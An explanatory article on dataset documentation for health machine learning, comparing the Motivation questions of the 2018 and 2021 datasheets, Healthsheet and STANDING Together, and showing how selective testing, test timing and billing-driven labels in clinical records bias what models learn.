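# Datasheets for health datasets: what the questions about purpose, gaps and funding are for

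## What is a datasheet for a dataset, and why does health data need one?

A datasheet for a dataset is a question-and-answer document that accompanies the data and describes its purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) for machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers have since adapted it to particular kinds of data, including health data. The first section, Motivation, contains questions about why the dataset exists and who paid for it. These are often hard to answer for hospital records because the people who recorded the data usually had no dataset in mind.

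### How a model depends on its dataset

Some drugs can damage the kidneys, and a hospital might want to predict how a given dose will affect a patient. *An Introduction to AI for Clinicians* (Lee, Carter and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a teaching example, with a table of seven rows. Each row is an *instance*. The level of the drug in the blood is a *feature*, an input the model may use. The measured kidney function is the *label*, the answer the model should learn to reproduce for each instance. At a drug level of 10 mg/L, the measured kidney function is 100 and the model predicts 95. At 40 mg/L, the measured kidney function is 55 and the model predicts 65.

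Training means shrinking those gaps. The training algorithm first boils them down to one number, the loss. A common choice is the mean squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of instance $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $n$ is the number of instances. For the seven rows it comes to about 51. The algorithm then adjusts each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times.

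This procedure doesn't check the table against anything outside it. Training would have run just as smoothly if the laboratory had entered the wrong kidney values or if all the patients had been young men.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a model can also fit the noise in them. Developers therefore hold some data back for testing, often by splitting one dataset in two. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, defines test data in its glossary as data that is never shown to the algorithm during training. Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, split the care records of 644,387 US adults, using 70% to train models that predict depression and 30% to test them.

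Tonge and Adams also varied the label. In one version, a patient counted as depressed if a clinician had entered a diagnosis code. In another, the patient had to score 26 or 27 out of 27 on a symptom questionnaire. A third version combined the two sources. All the models performed modestly, scoring between 0.62 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they relied on different features, with demographic ones weighing more heavily when the labels came from clinicians. Testing on held-out records can't show which label is right, because those records have the same kind of label as the training records. A developer has to find that out some other way, for instance by asking someone who knows how the labels were produced.

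### The comparison with electronic components

Gebru and colleagues modelled their datasheets on those used in electronics, where every component, however cheap, comes with a sheet of its technical characteristics. Their 2018 draft includes the example of a small aluminium capacitor, a part that stores electric charge. Its sheet gives the range of temperatures in which it works and how far its capacitance may differ from the stated value. It also includes a drawing with dimensions and pin connections, and a graph of how the capacitance changes over 1,000 hours. Gebru and colleagues also cite sheets ranging from 2 pages for a resistor to 56 for a family of semiconductors.

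Engineers need this detail because the textbook description of a component leaves out what matters in use. In theory, all resistors follow the same equation, but the permitted temperature range matters far more for a power resistor at high voltage than for a thin-film resistor on a computer's motherboard. A small deviation that looks harmless in one part can also have serious effects once the part is inside a larger system. The argument is that the same is true of datasets. For example, whether a collection of face photographs is good enough depends on whose faces the finished model will have to recognise.

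The draft also discusses why component sheets became universal. Hardware builders would refuse to buy a part without one. Sellers also have a reason to write them, since they may be liable if a part fails in a use they neglected to rule out. Neither pressure works well for datasets. Practitioners already train models on data whose limits they do not know, and when a model fails, it can be difficult to trace the failure, let alone the liability, back to a dataset. Gebru and colleagues conceded that this might slow the adoption of datasheets.

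The analogy with electronic components has a further weakness for health data. A manufacturer designs a capacitor for a specific job and can measure how well it does that job, whereas a hospital doesn't write its records to be training data. A dataset's funder may also have shaped which patients and diseases it covers, while an engineer choosing a capacitor rarely needs to know who paid for its design. The Motivation section, which covers purpose and funding, is therefore probably the part of the datasheet based least on electronics datasheets.

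### From the 2018 draft to the published questions

Gebru and colleagues wrote the first questions from their own experience and tried them on two well-known datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. They circulated the draft in March 2018 and revised it over roughly two years. They also took the questions to product teams at two large US technology companies and sometimes helped the teams answer them.

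After the trials, the researchers reworded questions to discourage bare yes-or-no answers and added a section on uses. They also moved legal and ethical questions from a separate section to the relevant stages of a dataset's life, where product teams were more likely to answer them. Lawyers then reviewed the draft, which asked whether a dataset complied with the European Union's data protection law. The researchers replaced such questions with requests for relevant facts, so that dataset creators would not have to make legal judgments about their own work.

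Gebru and colleagues published the final version of their datasheet in December 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 questions in it. The datasheet's seven sections cover motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance.

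The proposal has two aims. The first is to encourage dataset creators to reflect on their work, including their assumptions and the harm the data might cause. The second is to give dataset users, whom Gebru and colleagues call consumers, enough information to choose a dataset that suits their task and to avoid misusing it. Because of the first aim, creators should read the questions about composition and collection before they gather any data, while they can still change the plan. Gebru and colleagues also did not want software to generate the answers, because creators would then not have to reflect on them.

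When Gebru and colleagues completed a datasheet for the film reviews, which other people had assembled, they had to mark some answers as unknown. A datasheet like that can still help users, but it comes too late to make the original creators think, so it meets only one of the aims.

### Where health data come from

Two later projects applied the idea to health data. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022), from Google Research, drew on interviews with 21 experts to adapt the datasheet into a new questionnaire, also called Healthsheet. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 consensus recommendations from the international programme STANDING Together, 18 on documenting health datasets and 11 on using them. Neither project has made documentation routine. Heinke and colleagues could find only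 two completed Healthsheets.

Both projects pay close attention to where data came from. Alderman and colleagues use the term *data origin* for the event or setting that first produced the data. They sort origins into four groups: care delivery, public health surveillance and screening, research, and a mixed group that includes wearable devices, phone apps and consumer genetic tests.

Clinicians write care records to treat patients, and hospitals may also use them for billing and quality audits. Their contents depend on local documentation habits and even on how the hospital has configured its software. Care that a patient received elsewhere may be missing. An expert whom Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed described a good part of their own datasets as a "by-product", because staff had added diagnosis codes and other descriptions to understand the patient rather than for research.

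Clinics submit insurance claims to get paid. In *Real-World Data* (2024), a guidance document for drug companies, the FDA warns that a patient may have a disease that the claims do not reflect, and that claims can change for a while after submission as insurers adjust or correct them. The FDA says that existing electronic health care data, including claims, "were not developed for research purposes".

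Clinical trials do produce data for research, though usually for research on a treatment. The investigators decide who may take part, so the mix of participants can differ from the mix of patients in an ordinary clinic. But Alderman and colleagues note that trial data may include more complete information on ethnicity than routine records, because investigators have forms to complete.

Screening programmes look for disease in people without symptoms, who are quite unlike patients on a hospital ward. Phone app users often record their own data. Floodlight, one of the datasets that Rostamzadeh and colleagues examined, comes from smartphone tests for people with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. Some patients have tremor or poor eyesight that can make an app harder to use, so the illness itself may affect who appears in the data. The dataset also keeps growing, so a copy downloaded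 this year may differ from last year's.

A dataset can also combine data of different origins. Alderman and colleagues describe one built partly from app or wearable data and partly from an older dataset, which itself combined surveillance and research data. Someone using the newest dataset is working with data of three origins, but may have read only the newest dataset's documentation.

### Original purpose and purpose of release

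Nearly all of these data exist because somebody needed them for something else. Hospitals now routinely record care digitally, so large collections build up without any research project paying for the measurements. Using them for a new purpose, known as secondary use, is cheap compared with collecting new data. But the dataset then has two purposes, which are easy to confuse. The *original purpose* is the reason someone first recorded the data, and the *purpose of release* is the reason someone later assembled them and gave others access.

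MIMIC-IV, a much-used public database, was released to support a wide range of studies, but its data come from the electronic patient records of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays, according to *M3*, a paper on searching clinical data with language models. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain that hospitals typically keep such data in archives "not intended to support research". "To treat patients" and "to support research" are therefore both reasonable answers to a datasheet question about why the dataset was created, and a user needs both. The first helps to explain why a blood test is missing for a given patient, and the second explains why the database spans so many conditions. The STANDING Together recommendations accordingly treat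 the purpose of a dataset and the origin of its data as separate items.

"To support research" is also a very broad answer. Alderman and colleagues contrast a set of chest X-rays made for developing a pneumonia detector with a set that belongs to an imaging biobank and is open to many kinds of study. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that many health datasets are like the second set, released without a predefined task or labels. The data often come as a database in which one patient has several admissions, each with several days of measurements, and no column is the label until a researcher picks one. Collection may also run for years (eleven for MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV), and questions that interested nobody at the start can become important by the end.

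So the task is chosen later, often by other people, who may also have to construct the label. Acute kidney injury, for example, has several definitions, so two teams could derive different labels from the same records. This limits what the original creators can document, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot anticipate every use of a dataset. Rostamzadeh and colleagues respond by asking for the reasons behind each new version and task, and they hope that the wider community will supply them for the versions it makes.

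*EarlyDx* (2026) is a recent example of a task added in this way. This benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, is built entirely from MIMIC-IV and related collections from the same source, and it has its own datasheet. It tests how well models can name a patient's diagnoses from the evidence available at admission. Its creators considered existing benchmarks unsuitable, partly because those benchmarks use as labels the diagnoses that coders assigned over the full hospital stay. They also rule out using the benchmark in clinical decisions, although its records were first made as part of treating patients and later added to a public research database.

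Outsiders have trouble recovering the reasons for each of those steps. Rostamzadeh and colleagues searched official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles to fill in Healthsheets for three public datasets they had not created. They concluded that only the groups responsible could state the true motivation, and that anyone else could at best infer it.

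## What exactly do the templates ask about purpose, gaps, creators and funders?

The Motivation section of the 2021 datasheet has three questions and a space for other comments. Gebru and colleagues wanted it mainly to make creators state clearly why they built the dataset and disclose funding interests. Most of the composition questions are instead meant to help users decide whether the data suit their task.

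### The 2021 questions, one at a time

The first question has three parts: "For what purpose was the dataset created?", whether the creators had a specific task in mind, and whether there was a specific gap to fill. A purpose is a reason, such as helping hospitals notice kidney damage sooner. A task is something a model can do with the data, such as predicting tomorrow's kidney function from today's blood tests. A gap is something other datasets lack, such as data from children. A full answer covers all three and is specific enough for a reader to disagree with it. "We had no specific task in mind" is a good answer to the second part, but a blank is not, because a reader can't tell it from an oversight.

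The second question is which team or research group created the dataset, and on behalf of which company or institution. If a university group assembles a dataset under contract to a drug company, an answer that names only the group is true but misleading. The question doesn't prompt the creators to describe their medical knowledge or disclose whether any of them stands to gain from the dataset.

The third question is "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" If there was a grant, the answer should include the grantor and the grant's name and number. A reader can use the number to look up the award and often find out what the researchers had promised to do with the money. The question doesn't cover the funder's role in creating the dataset, so a complete answer may leave out whether the funder chose which patients to include.

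"Creation" is an awkward word for health data. Hospital records are expensive to produce, but patients, insurers or taxpayers have already paid for them as part of care. A research grant may pay only for turning the records into a database. A creator who names only the grant answers the funding question correctly without telling the reader who paid for the measurements.

Gebru and colleagues say when creators should answer the questions in most of the later sections, but not when they should answer those in Motivation. This is unfortunate because creators can later be held to a purpose they wrote down before collecting the data, while one written afterwards may simply describe whatever the data turned out to be good for.

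### What changed after the 2018 draft

The Motivation section in the 2018 draft by Gebru and colleagues asked why the dataset was created, what other tasks it could serve, whether anyone had already used it and who had funded it. It did not ask who had created it. The final version added that question, asked for grant details, and moved the questions about other tasks and earlier use to a new Uses section. That section also includes a new question about tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

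The draft made a stronger claim about funding than the 2021 version. Gebru and colleagues expected different fields to need different questions, since face photographs and health records raise different problems, but they thought some questions were "universal". Their first example was who paid for the data collection. In 2021 they said only that openness about funding "may be particularly relevant" for research datasets, and that creators could skip any question that didn't apply. It is hard to think of a dataset that the funding question doesn't apply to. Even a company that builds one for its own product can answer briefly, and users would want to know the answer.

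The draft had one more question about purpose, at the end of the section on preprocessing. It asked creators whether their collection and processing of the data achieved the motivation they had stated at the start and, if not, what the limitations were. The final list omits it. Gebru and colleagues report adding and removing questions in response to feedback, but don't say why they dropped this one. Perhaps it drew too many one-word yes answers, which they were trying to discourage throughout.

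No other question makes creators compare the finished dataset with their reason for making it. Two come close. One, under Composition, asks whether a sample represents the larger set it came from. Another, under Uses, asks whether anything about the data might affect future uses. A creator can answer both honestly and never make the comparison. Suppose a team sets out to help detect skin cancer in people of every skin tone, but recruits mainly at clinics with white patients. The Motivation section would give the aim and the Composition section would give the breakdown, and a hurried reader might take the aim for a description of the data. The 2018 question would have prompted the team to write, in so many words, that the dataset had fallen short. (The team could also have written "yes", of course. The question depended on honest answers as much as any other.)

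### How Healthsheet was made, and what it added

The 2018 draft suggested that people in each field might first agree on a few questions of their own. Rostamzadeh and colleagues set out to do that for health. They reviewed the literature on machine learning for health and wrote a first adaptation of the datasheet, which they called the Primary Healthsheet. They then interviewed 21 experts for between 30 minutes and three hours each, after sending them material at least three days ahead. They asked first about the experts' own difficulties with health datasets, then about specific questions in the Primary Healthsheet.

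Seven of the 21 interviewees had clinical expertise and six worked on machine learning for health. Others knew about product development, data infrastructure, privacy, law or bioethics. The researchers recruited the first people by email and the rest through referrals, so the group may well have leaned towards people who already cared about documentation. Nobody was listed as representing patients, and the researchers thought patients could greatly improve the questionnaire.

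The Healthsheet team tested the questions on three public datasets. MIMIC-III holds intensive-care records, MSOAC holds data from clinical trials in multiple sclerosis, and Floodlight holds data from smartphone tests for the same disease. The team first filled in the original datasheet to see what it missed, and later filled in the finished Healthsheet. They easily found who had funded MIMIC-III and MSOAC, but for Floodlight they could only assume from its website that the drug company Roche was the sponsor.

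Healthsheet keeps the three Motivation questions of 2021 and adds three more:

- which applications the dataset is meant to address, such as administration, software or research
- whether the creators discourage any types of use
- what backgrounds and expertise the creators have

The first overlaps with the older question about a specific task, but creators can answer it even if they had no task in mind. The second moves warnings up from the Uses section, which still has a similar question. The third is new in substance. As one interviewee pointed out, the team behind a collection of skin images should include clinicians as well as machine learning researchers.

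A separate part of the questionnaire deals with versions. Creators have to say what changed between versions and why they made the current one. Anyone who derives a new version with its own task or labels must also explain the reasons for them. According to the introduction to this part, the funding behind each version matters too, but no numbered question covers it. Creators could easily leave it out, and readers would not learn, for example, that a public grant paid for the records and a company paid for the labels.

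### The dispute over creators' demographics

The Primary Healthsheet also had a question about demographic disparities in the team behind a dataset. Rostamzadeh and colleagues included it because studies suggested that the make-up of research teams influences which problems get funded. Most interviewees were keen to keep it. Four wanted to prioritise other matters, such as inclusion criteria, labelling and the researchers' expertise, and two of them wanted to remove or change the question.

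One interviewee objected to the question using the example of sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people and receives much less research money than cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people. They accepted that social causes might explain why there was a cystic fibrosis dataset and no sickle cell one, but argued that the cystic fibrosis data would be the same if everyone on the team had been Black. They cared more about how the creators had defined a heart attack, since a poor definition can leave out women and ethnic minorities. Another interviewee thought the question too subjective, because ten white men from one university might sincerely consider themselves a diverse team by the standards of their field.

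On the other side, an interviewee who creates datasets described a systematic search of health machine learning projects from 2019. It found that researchers were more diverse when the data were public, while older white male professors tended to keep publishing from data that only internal investigators could access. This is better evidence for sharing data than for the disputed question, which is about who made a dataset, not who publishes from it.

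The sickle cell objection seems right for a user choosing data for one model. It is weaker for a funder looking across hundreds of datasets and wondering why some diseases have so many and others none. That funder would want to know about the teams, although reading individual datasheets is a slow way to find out.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote that they were adding two questions, one on the creators' demographics and one on their backgrounds and expertise, but the questionnaire published with their paper includes only the second. They do ask for the country, age, gender and race of anyone who labelled the data by hand. Asking about labellers is easier to defend because their judgments become part of the dataset.

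### STANDING Together's item 1.1c

STANDING Together covers most of the same topics in a single item, 1.1c. The item appeared in STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023), and Alderman and colleagues republished it a year later with an explanation. Creators should give their reasons for making the dataset, including its intended benefits, and any uses to avoid. They should also say who created it, declare any competing interests and name the funder.

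According to the explanation, the reasons matter because they may have influenced decisions made along the way. Creators may warn against a use because the law or research ethics rules it out, or because the data are not good enough for it. They should declare competing interests, whether real or perceived, and say so in writing if they have none. That way, readers won't take a missing statement to mean that there are no competing interests. Neither the datasheet nor Healthsheet has a question about competing interests.

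Item 1.1c covers a dataset's purpose but doesn't mention gaps, so creators could meet it in full without naming any other dataset. Alderman and colleagues define purpose as the reason someone created the dataset and made it available, for example to develop a particular algorithm, run a competition or provide a general resource. Users need this information because, under a companion item, they should report how that purpose differs from the intended use of their tool.

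The programme settled the wording through a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals in rounds and the organisers revise them in between. A systematic review and a survey produced 30 draft items. In the first online round, in autumn 2022, 194 people voted on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". The second round had 106 voters, and the third, which concerned only one late proposal, had 71. The voters came from 25 countries. On average across the rounds, about 31% were computer or data scientists, 21% health professionals and 16% members of the public.

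In the online voting, an item was dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. At a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023, 26 participants removed three items and added one. An item needed 70% of the votes to stay, and the group had to discuss it again if a tenth or more abstained. This group decided what stayed after a much larger one had shaped the wording. Their agreement is good evidence that people in many roles consider these facts worth recording, but they did not test whether recording them improves a dataset or a model.

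The four documents compare as follows.

| Subject | 2018 draft | 2021 datasheet | Healthsheet | STANDING Together 1.1c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with intended benefits |
| Gap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses to avoid | No | Yes, under Uses | Yes, under Motivation and Uses | Yes |
| Creators | No | Team and institution | Team, institution and expertise | Names and competing interests |
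| Funder | Yes | Yes, with grant details | Yes, with grant details | Yes |
| Reason for each version | No | No | Yes | No |
| Whether the result achieved the purpose | Yes | No | No | No |

### The answers for MIMIC-III

Rostamzadeh and colleagues published a completed Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They had not created the dataset and worked from public sources, so a weak answer in the Healthsheet may mean only that the dataset's creators had never published a better one.

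They wrote that the dataset "was created for research and development in electronic health records", a purpose that would fit almost any database of hospital records. They named no gap, although they were asked for one. Their answer about applications is "broadly healthcare research", with a note that the dataset was released without specific tasks. That is also vague, but it is accurate and lets users know they will have to define their own task and labels.

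The answer about discouraged uses is that nobody may commercialise the data, because the licence restricts them to lawful scientific research. This covers what users are allowed to do, but not what the data are fit for. The more useful warnings are elsewhere in the document, for example that all the records come from one hospital and may not represent patients outside intensive care. Later, under Uses, the answer to a similar question is that no specific task is officially banned. Someone who read only that answer would miss the restriction to research.

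The datasheet names the creators as the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology "and their collaborators", with a link. A later answer, about data collection, lists Philips Health Care among the collaborators. Philips also made one of the two record systems that the data came from. That isn't necessarily a problem, but a question about competing interests would bring this kind of connection into the Motivation section.

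The funding answer is the best of the set. It names the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and gives two grant numbers with their dates, 2003 to 2013 and 2014 to 2018. But the records begin in 2001, two years before the first grant, so these grants can't have paid for the earliest measurements, even if the answer is exact about the database.

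The researchers wrote that they could not easily find information about the creators' backgrounds and expertise. When asked why this version was made, they answered that it extends MIMIC-II with newer data and corrections, which describes the changes but doesn't give a reason for them.

### The answers for ASD-FEAT

*ASD-FEAT* (Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for predicting autism from the behaviour of infants and toddlers. It includes a datasheet that the dataset's creators completed themselves, based on the 2021 template. The dataset covers 1,886 three-minute play sessions with 318 children between 6 and 36 months old. The team has not released the videos. Users get measurements computed from them, such as the direction of the child's gaze, and labels that trained coders added frame by frame.

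A reader can test its statement of purpose. The team wanted to enable reproducible research on predicting autism risk from short play videos while protecting the children's privacy. The gap, according to the datasheet, is that existing public datasets are small, don't follow children from 6 to 36 months, or contain raw video that is hard to share. The main text supports this by comparing four other datasets, including one of 121 children aged 15 to 30 months and another of 32 children who had already been diagnosed and were in therapy.

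The answer about creators describes a team from the University of Kentucky and the University of California, Davis, made up of computer vision specialists and clinicians who study child development. It includes their expertise, which isn't part of the 2021 question. The funding answer gives an NIH grant number and mentions computing support from a programme run by Oracle. Under Uses, the team rules out trying to identify the children, commercial diagnosis without clinical validation and regulatory clearance, and using the data in settings such as employment screening and insurance.

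The Motivation section does not explain that the videos come from a study with its own original purpose, or that the study's recruitment determined which children were included. The videos date from 2009 to 2019, and many of the infants in the study had an older sibling with autism. This information appears in the sections on composition and collection. The funding answer refers to "this work", so it is unclear whether the same grant also paid for the recordings.

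The question dropped after 2018 would have helped here. The purpose of ASD-FEAT is to support early screening, but 17% of its children have autism, compared with about 3.2% of US children. If a screening model correctly flagged 80% of children with autism and correctly cleared 80% of the others, about 45 of every 100 children it flagged in a group like ASD-FEAT's would have autism, compared with about 12 in the general population. Liaqat and colleagues give both prevalence figures and tell users to recalibrate, but they do so under Composition and Uses, where a reader who stopped at the purpose would miss the warning.

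### How a scoring rubric would mark them

The judgments above are informal, and some researchers would like something more systematic. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) makes the complaint that datasheets improve transparency but come with no standard way to measure a dataset's quality. Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris (2025), in *AI Data Development*, offer a scorecard with seven criteria for Motivation. Each earns 1 for a full answer, 0 for a vague or partial one and −1 for none. The score for the section is the average,

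$$M = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the mark for criterion $i$. An average below 0.39 counts as red, one between 0.39 and 0.79 as yellow, and anything higher as green. Applied to the two Motivation sections alone, and fairly strictly, the criteria give these marks.

| Criterion | MIMIC-III | ASD-FEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0 | 1 |
| Research gap | −1 | 1 |
| Intended use cases | 0 | 0 |
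| Development team | 0 | 1 |
| Backing organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Funding sources | 1 | 1 |
| Potential impact | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.00 (red) | 0.57 (yellow) |

A more generous marker might give MIMIC-III full credit for its purpose and its team, which would raise its score to 0.29, which is still red. ASD-FEAT could reach 1.00 if the marker counted the further uses and the discussion of impact elsewhere in the paper.

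Bahiru and colleagues themselves scored MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and gave it a perfect 1.00 for Motivation. The difference probably has a lot to do with who answered. In their study, each dataset's owner chose answers on a form from drop-down lists, while outsiders pieced together the MIMIC-III answers in sentences. All four datasets in the study scored 1.00 for Motivation, including one of face photographs and one about reoffending after prison, and all four were rated red for their collection process. If every owner gets full marks, the Motivation score can't help a user choose between datasets.

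The criteria have other weaknesses for health data. A general-purpose database loses marks for not listing use cases, even if its creators deliberately kept it general. There are no marks for the original purpose of the data, so the infant sibling study makes no difference to the ASD-FEAT score. A creator who clearly identifies a gap earns the full mark whether or not the gap exists, because the marker doesn't have to check the answer against other datasets.

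## How does the original purpose of health data affect what a model learns?

The reason for recording health data affects who has a record, what staff measure and when, and what the label means. Any of these can cause a model to make errors even if it scores well on its own test data, so a scorecard that ignores the data's original purpose can miss the problem.

### What a model learns and what a hospital wants

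Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient has some condition. With enough training examples, its answer approaches

$$P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid X,\, R=1),$$

where $X$ stands for the patient's measurements, $\tilde{Y}$ is the recorded label (1 if the record says the patient has the condition), and $R=1$ means that the patient is in the dataset and has a label. The hospital wants something else:

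$$P(Y=1 \mid X)$$

among its own patients, where $Y$ is the true condition, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

The effect of $R$ follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for conditional probabilities:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid X, R=1)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid X)}{P(Y=0 \mid X)} \times \frac{P(R=1 \mid Y=1, X)}{P(R=1 \mid Y=0, X)}.$$

The left side is the odds of having the condition among patients in the dataset with a given set of measurements. It equals the odds among all patients with those measurements, multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is how many times likelier a sick patient is to be in the dataset than a healthy patient with the same measurements. If it is 1, the selection does not distort the estimate. A dataset with far too many old people can therefore give the right answer, provided that age is one of the measurements and that old people were included for reasons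 unrelated to the condition.

Next comes the label. If it catches a share $s$ of the true cases and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the other patients, the model learns

$$P(\tilde{Y}=1 \mid X, R=1) = s\,p + f\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the true risk among patients in the dataset, $P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1)$.

Suppose one in ten patients with certain measurements has the condition, and sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to be in the dataset. Among the patients included, the odds of having the condition rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a risk of 25%. If the diagnosis codes record only 60% of cases and are never given to healthy patients, the model learns a risk of 15%. This is fairly close to the true 10% only because the two errors partly cancel. A new billing rule that made the codes more complete would move the model's estimate further from the true risk.

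There is no equally simple formula for $X$, because the same number can mean different things depending on why someone took the measurement.

### Who has a record

Some people never appear in routine records because barriers keep underserved groups away from health services, as Alderman and colleagues point out. People preparing a dataset sometimes also drop patients who don't fit its main categories, for example because it has only two genders. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury that performed worse for women because of the sex imbalance in its training data.

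A patient in the hospital's records may still have no label. Hospitals test people in order to treat them, so doctors order a test when they suspect something. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines how this affects models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart. Doctors decide whom to test from both the ECG and other clinical information, which might include how the patient describes the pain, but the model gets only the ECG.

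A patient with a normal ECG therefore tends to get the test only if something else worries the doctor. Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 20 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
| Patients the doctors test | 60 | 1,000 |
| Tested patients with the condition | 15 (25%) | 200 (20%) |

A model trained on the tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is more dangerous than an abnormal one. Held-out data wouldn't expose the mistake, since they would also contain only tested patients. The doctors practiced good medicine, finding 15 of the 20 hidden cases with only 60 tests. But the better doctors are at choosing whom to test, the more misleading their records become as training data for this model.

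Medical statisticians have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. It arises when only selected patients get the definitive test, which leads researchers to misjudge the accuracy of a cheaper test.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a cruder case. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19, or predicted its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They searched for papers from January to early October 2020, examined 61 in detail and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. (The version later published in a journal covers 62 studies, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, with the same conclusion.)

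Sixteen of the 61 papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays as their comparison group, and commonly failed to mention that the patients in it were between one and five years old. If the COVID-19 patients are all adults, a model can score well just by telling children from adults. In that case no child with COVID-19 can enter the combined dataset, so the ratio in the formula above is zero for a child's X-ray, and the model learns a risk of zero. The collection may be good for studying pneumonia in small children. The problem arose when other people combined it with X-rays of adults.

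Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from such images. A model could still tell which collection an image came from, scoring between 0.92 and almost 1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It could even "diagnose" COVID-19 with a score of 0.68, using something other than the state of the lungs.

People shared images for their own reasons, and Roberts and colleagues think that published cases were probably more interesting, unusual or severe than average. Many public repositories let anyone upload an image, with no assurance that the patient had COVID-19. Of the 32 papers that used public data, 27 were rated "unclear" for risk of bias in their labels, generally because they used labels taken directly from whoever made the dataset.

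Some people then merged existing collections and released them under new names, which made the origins even harder to trace. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". The creators of one such dataset had not realised that one of the collections they merged already contained another. In a separate case, developers tested a model on a dataset they believed was separate from their training data, but it included both of the collections they had trained the model on.

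### What staff measure, and when

In a research study, a protocol usually specifies which blood tests everyone gets. On a ward, clinicians order a test because something about the patient seems to call for it, so the order itself is evidence about the patient, even before anyone has seen the result.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 types of laboratory test in the records of all 669,452 eligible patients who had visited either of two large Boston hospitals in one year, 2005 to 2006. For 233 of the tests, merely having had the test was associated with whether the records showed the patient as alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Of these, 211 were associated with a higher chance of death. The other 22 were associated with a lower chance and included cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically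 ordered at routine check-ups.

They then compared two kinds of simple model for each test, one that used the result and one that instead used the timing: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind, if there was one. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those, the timing predicted better than the result.

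Doctors use the white blood cell count as a quick sign of infection, among other things, and an abnormal count is usually a bad sign. But three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 93.0% for those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with a high count at that time. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are doing well. The gap was larger for repeat tests. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and above 95% for those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

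Suppose a developer trains a model on these records and sells it to a hospital that draws everyone's blood at 4 am so that the results are ready for the morning round. The time of a test there carries much less information about how ill a patient is, but the model would still treat a 4 am test as a sign of illness. The variables in $X$ have the same names and units in both hospitals, and both record them correctly.

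Agniel and colleagues object to calling such effects noise, since the timing reflects a doctor's judgment that often appears nowhere else in the record. Whether the data's original purpose does harm depends on the new use. A model for use in the same hospital may do better with the timing than without it, at least until the hospital changes its routines. A researcher who wants to learn about the body from a white cell count would want to remove the same pattern.

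The study has limits. Its models were deliberately simple, and a fuller model with diagnoses and medicines would probably rely less on the time of day. Some test results also follow the body's daily rhythms. Whether a patient was in hospital or visiting a clinic explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour for white cell counts. The data are about twenty years old, although doctors presumably still order tests for the patients they are worried about.

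Medical images have the same problem. Roberts and colleagues note that staff usually X-ray a patient's chest from back to front, but do it from front to back when the patient is too sick to move. An algorithm might therefore learn to recognise the direction of the X-ray instead of signs of severe disease.

### What the label means

People enter diagnosis codes during care, often to get paid, so the codes reflect more than a patient's disease. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date on a diabetes code is when the doctor made the diagnosis, not when the patient developed the disease. The code for a visit may also depend more on payment rules than on why the patient came. They cite research in which clinics made many more new diagnoses related to depression once they could earn money by screening for it, an increase that could happen even if depression had not become more common.

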